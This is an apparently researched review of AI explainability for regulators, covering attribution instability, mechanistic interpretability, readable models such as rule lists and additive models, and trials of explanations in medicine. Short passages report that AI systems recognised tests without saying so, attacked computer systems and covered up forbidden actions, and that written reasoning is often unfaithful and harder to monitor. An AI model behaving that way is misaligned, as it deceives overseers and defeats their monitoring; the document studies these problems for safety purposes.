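Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the ratio. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least 25 models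 and averaging their SHAP values, which gives stable results but reports some inputs as tied.

They also describe a lender's stated main reason for refusing a loan in such cases as a coin flip. That is a little unfair to SHAP, which may describe each model correctly. The choice of model is the arbitrary step. The lender can honestly report what its chosen model did, but it can't honestly suggest that the data established income as the main reason when SHAP would have ranked a different factor first for an equally good model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found a related problem, in which different kinds of model made matching predictions but received different SHAP attributions.

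### Reading the network from inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a network do and how they produce its behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early description by Elhage and colleagues, who compared the aim to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. If it succeeded, it would explain how a learned model produces its behaviour, which the model's actual source code does not.

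Researchers begin with activations, the numbers that units pass to one another while a model runs. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that trigger it, for example "Texas" or "legal language". Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call these autoencoders a valuable tool. But the rewritten activations match the originals only approximately, so the features leave out some of what the model is doing.

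Researchers use circuit tracing to study how features affect each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram because changing the supposed cause changed the answer.

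The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model did. It did not explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to, and it left some of the calculation in error terms that nobody could interpret. Analysing a single short prompt could take hours of human work. The success rate is respectable for a scientific instrument, but too low for a hospital to promise patients an explanation.

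Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in 2026 that individual units are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. According to testingthewaters, the company could remove the weakest 92% of unit activations in a model while increasing its prediction loss by only 2.9%, and most units had a single identifiable role. testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs. Labelling every unit would also not be enough to explain a model's answer, which requires showing how the units worked together.

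### Translating activity into text

A newer approach skips the dictionary and uses a language model to describe the activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One turns activations into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

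Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test of its behaviour without this appearing in its output. Reading the model's answers would not have revealed this, nor would publishing the weights for people to inspect by eye. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

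A system can be trained to describe a model's activations in English so that the activations can be rebuilt from the description, but this training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. A description might contain enough truth to rebuild the activations and still include false details. Because the English is fluent, a reader may find the false details as convincing as the true ones. Such a description can give an investigator a good lead, but it needs corroboration before anyone relies on it.

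Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improvement to another tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The original version averaged over many positions in a text, including some that contributed mostly noise. The new version learns to discard the worst of these and more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary.

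### The move away from complete explanation

Two leading laboratories no longer have fully explaining how a model works as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

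One reason Lindsey gives is that investigators want to know why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

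The decision does not prove that complete explanation is impossible. A team can abandon a goal because something else is more urgent, and Anthropic's team continues to study the basic science of how models work. But these researchers have full access to the models, a great deal of computing power and a strong interest in succeeding. If they do not expect a complete explanation soon, a regulator has little reason to expect one from a hospital or a car maker.

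### Does a model's written reasoning help?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is sometimes a poor explanation of how they produced the answer. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Circuit tracing showed that it had used two parallel routes, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit.

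In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. Written reasoning tends to be more informative on hard problems, where a model may need to write out the steps to reach the answer.

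That advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can still expose misconduct that a model describes openly, but reasoning that mentions no misconduct is weak evidence that none occurred.

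### Which explanations are feasible now?

If a system has a modest number of meaningful inputs, the most dependable way to learn what would have changed an outcome is to change the inputs and run the system again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated querying over complicated attribution methods. Trying 20 values for each of ten inputs, one input at a time, takes 200 runs, but trying every combination would take about ten trillion. Repeated querying can therefore show what would have changed a particular applicant's outcome, but not how the system behaves in every case.

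Investigators can look for the causes of a large language model's answer in its activations, then test their theory by altering those activations. This requires white-box access and skilled staff, and it will sometimes fail. It is more realistic for investigating a serious accident than for explaining millions of routine decisions.

Safety-critical uses often need assurance about how a system will behave, which neither kind of explanation provides. Explaining why a car braked on one occasion, for example, does not establish that it will brake on the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI goes unused in many such settings because developers cannot fully set limits on its behaviour. If the Lords' "full and satisfactory explanation" means a complete account of how a large network reached its answer, no provider can supply one today, and the rule would effectively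 ban such networks in favour of models that are readable by design.

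## Should simpler models be required where stakes are high?

The House of Lords committee wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to mandate more transparent kinds of AI, even if they were less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that more transparent models are often just as accurate, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She had worked on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not found a high-stakes decision that needed a black box.

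Rudin mainly objects to keeping a black box and adding a post hoc explanation. An explanation that matches the model's predictions 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and if it always matched, people could use it instead of the model. Opacity also makes it harder to account for factors a model leaves out. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know the score omits it.

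Rudin offers two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were at the same task. Neither goes as far as the Lords committee, because neither would make anyone accept a less accurate model.

### A rule list that matched COMPAS

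A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. A program called CORELS produced this one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
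- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules,

where λ is a penalty for length. With λ at 0.005, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 5 more of every 1,000 training cases. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, used this setting to compare CORELS with COMPAS on ten test sets. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from one test set to another, so this is a tie.

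The rule list uses three facts about a person, while COMPAS uses more than 130. If clerks enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms for the rule list.

Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so comparing it with a short list of rules shows only that a secret model had no advantage over a public one. The comparison does not show that a short list can match a large neural network. Rudin cites better evidence on that point from other studies, in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

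Both COMPAS and the rule lists were wrong about a third of the time and had much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people. Being readable did not make the rule lists fair, but it would let a 19-year-old man with no record see that the list predicts his arrest from his age and sex alone, and ask a court whether that is acceptable.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin explains such ties by arguing that many problems have a large number of almost equally accurate models. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model whose error on the training data is within some margin of the best model's. If the best loan model gets 200 of 1,000 past loans wrong and the margin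 is one percentage point, the set includes every model that gets 210 or fewer wrong.

Noise tends to make the set larger. If repayment depends partly on illnesses and job losses that no application form records, even the best model will make many mistakes, and many different formulas will do about as well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports proofs of this link in specific cases. Semenova and colleagues then show that the set must also contain a simple model if simple functions can closely approximate the complicated ones.

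They also tested 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing complexity. In every dataset, the best model's error first fell as the models became more complex and then levelled off. This is good evidence that extra complexity soon stops helping within those families of model, but it is little evidence about images, where small trees may be unable to capture the useful patterns.

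The theory does not provide a way to find the simple model, and the search can be computationally very hard. As a quick first check based on the theory, Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard methods on the data. If the methods all perform similarly, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

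Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. But another method, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

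The rule was medically absurd, but it described the records correctly. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. As a result, they died less often than the average patient. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

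The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining it without the asthma input, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had got wrong. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially aggressive care, and the network would have recommended sending them home as well. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

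### Additive models

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model. The invented lender's formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt, is a very simple additive model, in which every extra £1,000 of debt counts the same. A generalised additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve that the training program fits to the data:

Risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + …

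A doctor can inspect each curve as a graph. Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms for pairs of inputs, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

The model adds up the contributions and converts the total score into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score). A score of −2.2 means a 10% risk of death, close to the average in these data. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that score to −1.2 or higher and the risk to at least 23%.

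The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. With the paired terms, it had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees, two black-box methods that combine many decision trees. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it at roughly 0.86, almost the same as the readable model.

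The later model had again learned that asthma lowered risk. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s rules had not revealed either pattern. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a scientific meeting, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned false lessons about chest pain and heart disease as well. The rules therefore exposed one dangerous error but left others hidden, so a hospital should not assume a model is safe just because nobody has spotted a strange rule in it.

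Additive models can also grow too large to review in full. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model performed as well as boosted trees but had more than 4,000 terms. Doctors can usefully sort the terms by how much each adds to one patient's risk and read the top few, but nobody can review the whole model as the researchers reviewed the pneumonia graphs.

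Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the asthma error. The test patients had received the same aggressive care, so a model would have scored better by giving people with asthma a low risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for insurers, who want to know who will die under normal care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment. A critic could reply that the real mistake was using data about treated patients to answer a question about untreated ones, and that a careful doctor could have noticed this without reading any model. That is true of asthma, but anyone is less likely to have anticipated every condition that changes how doctors treat pneumonia.

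### The case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out this argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. On this view, patients mainly need to know that a treatment works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted it.

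London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits outweigh the risks of lower accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a 2021 review, argues against Rudin that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

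London and Rudin disagree less than this suggests. Rudin's stricter rule applies only where a readable model does equally well, so it would never force a hospital to miss more cancers. London's objection does count against the position of the Lords committee, which was willing to accept a loss of accuracy but did not say how much or in return for what.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a black-box problem at all. It argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that focusing on it narrows the range of solutions people consider. If the worry is discrimination, for instance, a regulator can compare error rates between groups directly. The rule lists that matched COMPAS support this, since reading the rules would not have revealed the racial disparity. But a regulator can only run tests that somebody has thought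 of, whereas reading the pneumonia model revealed problems nobody was looking for.

Another objection is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Some witnesses made this point to the Lords committee, and Zerilli and colleagues developed it in 2019. Hatherley and colleagues quote them as saying that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If patients accept that from doctors, it seems arbitrary to demand more from software.

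Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems outright, but point out that interpretable systems may still be preferable where there is a choice. A mistaken model could also harm more patients than a doctor with the same mistaken belief about asthma, because hundreds of hospitals could install it.

Hatherley and colleagues' main reply to London is that an accurate output does not help a patient unless a doctor acts on it correctly. Doctors may ignore a system they do not understand, even when it outperforms them, so a less accurate system that they do understand could lead to better health. This is a sound reason to doubt that accuracy alone should decide which system to use. But they argue only that a simpler system could have this effect, and they do not present a trial in which one did.

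The debate has since moved towards what evidence could justify trust in an opaque model. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu concluded in April 2026 that people can trust a model nobody can explain if the model is justifiable. In the pneumonia case, a high score on past patients would not have been enough to justify trust, because the hospital planned to treat future patients differently.

### Where the trade-off is real

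Recent evidence supports Rudin's argument for many tabular datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, against nine alternatives. In one comparison it scored 0.843, while the best black box scored 0.844. It assessed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the top-scoring black box took about 19 minutes. The paper attributes the high accuracy reported in this field to inputs that give away the answer, not to better kinds of model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also found explainable boosting machines competitive with leading black boxes on standard datasets.

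Readable methods are not interchangeable, however. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets, three of which appear below. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give each category equal weight. XGBoost is a black box made of boosted trees. XNNTab is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable.

| Model | Dataset CR | Dataset CO | Dataset GE |
|---|---|---|---|
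| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.701 | 0.476 | 0.224 |
| Decision tree (readable) | 0.645 | 0.844 | 0.448 |
| XNNTab (readable, according to its designers) | 0.700 | 0.878 | 0.634 |
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.716 | 0.942 | 0.638 |

A regulator could require logistic regression on the CR dataset with little loss of performance, but on the GE dataset the loss would be a large one. XNNTab, a neural network with readable features, nearly eliminates that loss, but someone would have to decide whether it is as open to inspection as a four-line rule list. The comparison also left out additive models, so it may overstate how much performance is lost by requiring a readable model.

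A regulator would be unwise to prescribe one interpretable method for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) did best at predicting quantities. Models designed to be especially compact took significantly longer to train. An older comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, described in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), found that black boxes were more accurate than interpretable models, but only by a limited margin.

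The trade-off is harder to avoid with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Theodoros Evgeniou told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that black boxes were "by far the best" for accuracy in medical imaging. Rudin's answer is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they come from, though results on bird pictures are weak evidence about tumours. The networks are also only partly readable, because a person can see which patches were matched, but the earlier layers that determine whether two patches are similar remain opaque.

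With text, the performance gap between readable and complex models depends on the task. A short list of keywords may sort simple messages well enough, but nobody has a readable model that can summarise a patient's notes as well as a large language model can. A rule requiring readable models would in effect ban the use of models for such work.

### What would justify twenty missed cancers?

Rudin's weaker rule is the better starting point for regulators. If a maker has to report how well the best readable model performs, the regulator learns whether there is a trade-off between readability and performance. The maker has an incentive to build a poor readable model for the comparison, so the regulator should let outsiders try to beat it on the same data. If outsiders' readable models match the black box, Rudin's stricter rule becomes reasonable. Otherwise, the regulator faces the choice that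 the Lords committee described.

Suppose that, among 1,000 people with cancer, a black-box model detects 92% of the cancers and a readable model detects 90%. The readable model misses 100 cancers, 20 more than the black box's 80. Using the readable model is justified only if its readability prevents at least as much harm as the 20 extra missed cancers cause, and avoiding 20 unnecessary biopsies would not be enough.

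Doctors might make up the difference by noticing when the readable model is wrong. If they caught none of the black box's 80 misses, they would need to catch 20 of the readable model's 100. But they would probably catch some of both. If they caught 8 of the black box's misses, leaving 72, they would need to catch 28 of the readable model's misses to leave the same number.

Readability could also help if the black box had learned a pattern that fails elsewhere. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. If a black box fell from 92% to 88% at a hospital with different equipment while the readable model stayed at 90%, the readable model would find 20 more cancers there.

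The black box's advantage also depends on doctors trusting its results. If they wrongly dismissed 20 of the 920 cancers it correctly flags, or just over 2%, and none of the 900 the readable model flags, the two models would save the same number of patients.

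## Do explanations help the people who use them?

The calculation about missed cancers assumed that doctors might catch a readable model's mistakes because they can see how it works. Researchers have tested such assumptions by giving people a model's advice, showing only some of them the reasons behind it, and comparing the groups' decisions.

### Seeing and understanding

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes assume that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, and ask whether opening a black box would be enough even if someone could do it. Their concern is fair because Anthropic's researchers can inspect every weight in Claude and still can't fully explain how it works.

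The statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a more practical test, which he credits to the philosopher Onora O'Neill. According to his slides, *Trustworthy Algorithms*, disclosed information must also be accessible, intelligible, useable and assessable, so that people can find, understand, act on and check it. The invented lender's formula would pass most of this test if the lender published it, but applicants could not assess it without evidence of how well it predicts repayment. In *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, Spiegelhalter (2020) separates claims people make about an algorithm, such as "this formula predicts repayment well", from claims the algorithm produces, such as "this applicant is a bad risk". Explaining one refusal does not show that the formula predicts well in general.

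### The flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the invented lender's formula. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two facts about each flat or eight. All these groups saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model. A further group estimated the prices without a model.

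People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although all of them would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The model overpriced the last two flats, which were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weights could have worked out that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of participants who could not see the weights. A repeat with 750 new participants and typical American prices gave the same result.

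Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual flats almost eliminated the gap between the groups. A hospital could likewise ask doctors for their own diagnosis first and flag unusual patients, though it would need to know which patients are unusual for the model.

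This is consistent with the pneumonia case, in which researchers found the asthma error by studying a model before anyone used it. The participants here were reading the weights while doing another task. At least in the first three experiments, they were also laypeople paid a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to be careful.

### Explanations that persuade

Many studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Persuading people to agree with such an AI will raise their score, whether or not they understand it, and they would do better still by leaving the task to the AI.

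Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted text or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

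On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining the recommended answer reached 88%. The AI's advice helped, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement on this task or the other two.

Explanations had two opposite effects that the averages do not show. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people became more willing to accept its advice in both cases. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. The book reviews were a partial exception, because one type of explanation there helped people when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by a person did not work significantly better than computed ones, so more faithful explanation methods would probably not have solved the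 problem.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a model the researchers had systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

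Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased model, explanations raised their accuracy by about 2 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore does not prove that the explanations were useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI, so explanations of this type were a poor safeguard.

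*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) misreads the 9.1-point fall in accuracy as evidence that transparency can be counterproductive. Accuracy fell further without the explanations. The biased predictions caused the fall, and the explanations did not reverse it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

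### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, it expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

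It did matter whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In an experiment with the same design on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a hospital may protect patients better by keeping its doctors skilled than by giving them longer explanations.

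Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, the overall pattern was the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. But this time, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation.

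That is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it is weak. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. The finding also concerns only the gain over people working alone. Bansal and colleagues showed that explanations can produce such a gain by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are.

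### Trials with newer systems

The most informative recent trial with doctors tested CORA, a language model assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering, and cites its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), who built CORA, report the trial in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

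The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The results depended heavily on whether a doctor thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | Source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

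The doctors had good reason to be swayed by the sources. When most of the doctors who rated CORA's sources thought they supported its answer, CORA was right on 93% of the questions, compared with 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two thirds of the doctors who had been right gave up their answer.

The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible to begin with. Every doctor saw CORA's answers with sources attached, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the sources rather than the answers themselves. In this trial, CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that current systems outperform. A more accurate model would mislead doctors less often, but the trial gives no reason to think doctors would be better at spotting its remaining errors.

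Two smaller studies from 2026 are no more encouraging. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnoses. Half the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations, though this figure does not show how many would have trusted them without explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles saw an AI's answer and then an explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation.

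Some clinicians seem to benefit from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but did not significantly help experts. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the image being read than when explanations compared it to typical examples. The benefit evidently depends on the type of explanation and the reader's experience, so a general rule that clinical AI must "explain itself" would be too vague to guarantee any improvement.

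### When an answer is cheap to check

The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In its five studies, 731 people had to find a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because checking the AI's explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to follow or paid more for correct answers.

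Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. This would account for many disappointing results in other studies. If checking an explanation means reading a whole passage, people might as well answer the question unaided, and those in a hurry will accept the advice.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their review lists 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people using the AI did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations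 allowed checking, and they did so after the studies' results were known.

On this theory, an explanation can describe perfectly how a model works and still be of little use to the person deciding. If a risk tool correctly reports that a defendant's age and prior offences produced a high score, the judge still can't check whether the defendant will reoffend. Likewise, a highlighted patch may show a radiologist where a model found signs of pneumonia, but the radiologist must still decide whether the patch shows pneumonia. A cited guideline is easier to check because a doctor can read the recommendation. CORA's sources were of this kind, and doctors still misjudged some of them, so people may not check an explanation well even when it is easy to check.

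### Testing the doctor and the system together

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explainable AI offers a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. They doubted that current methods could create justified trust or reduce bias in these decisions, and considered thorough validation a better safeguard. Validation measures whether decisions are correct, which is what patients need. A trial that includes the clinicians who will use a system also shows whether they rely on it too much, which can't be learned from testing the model alone.

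A system's effect on clinicians can matter more than its advice. Spiegelhalter's slides describe a computer system for patients with abdominal pain that was "fairly useless" but still helped. The forms and the computer encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. More of their initial diagnoses were correct, and surgeons performed fewer operations. Nobody could have predicted these effects from the program's code. Spiegelhalter proposes evaluating algorithms in four phases, like medicines, ending with surveillance in routine use.

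Validation can fail too. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the asthma error in the pneumonia project. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against critics who doubt that the techniques behind them are reliable.

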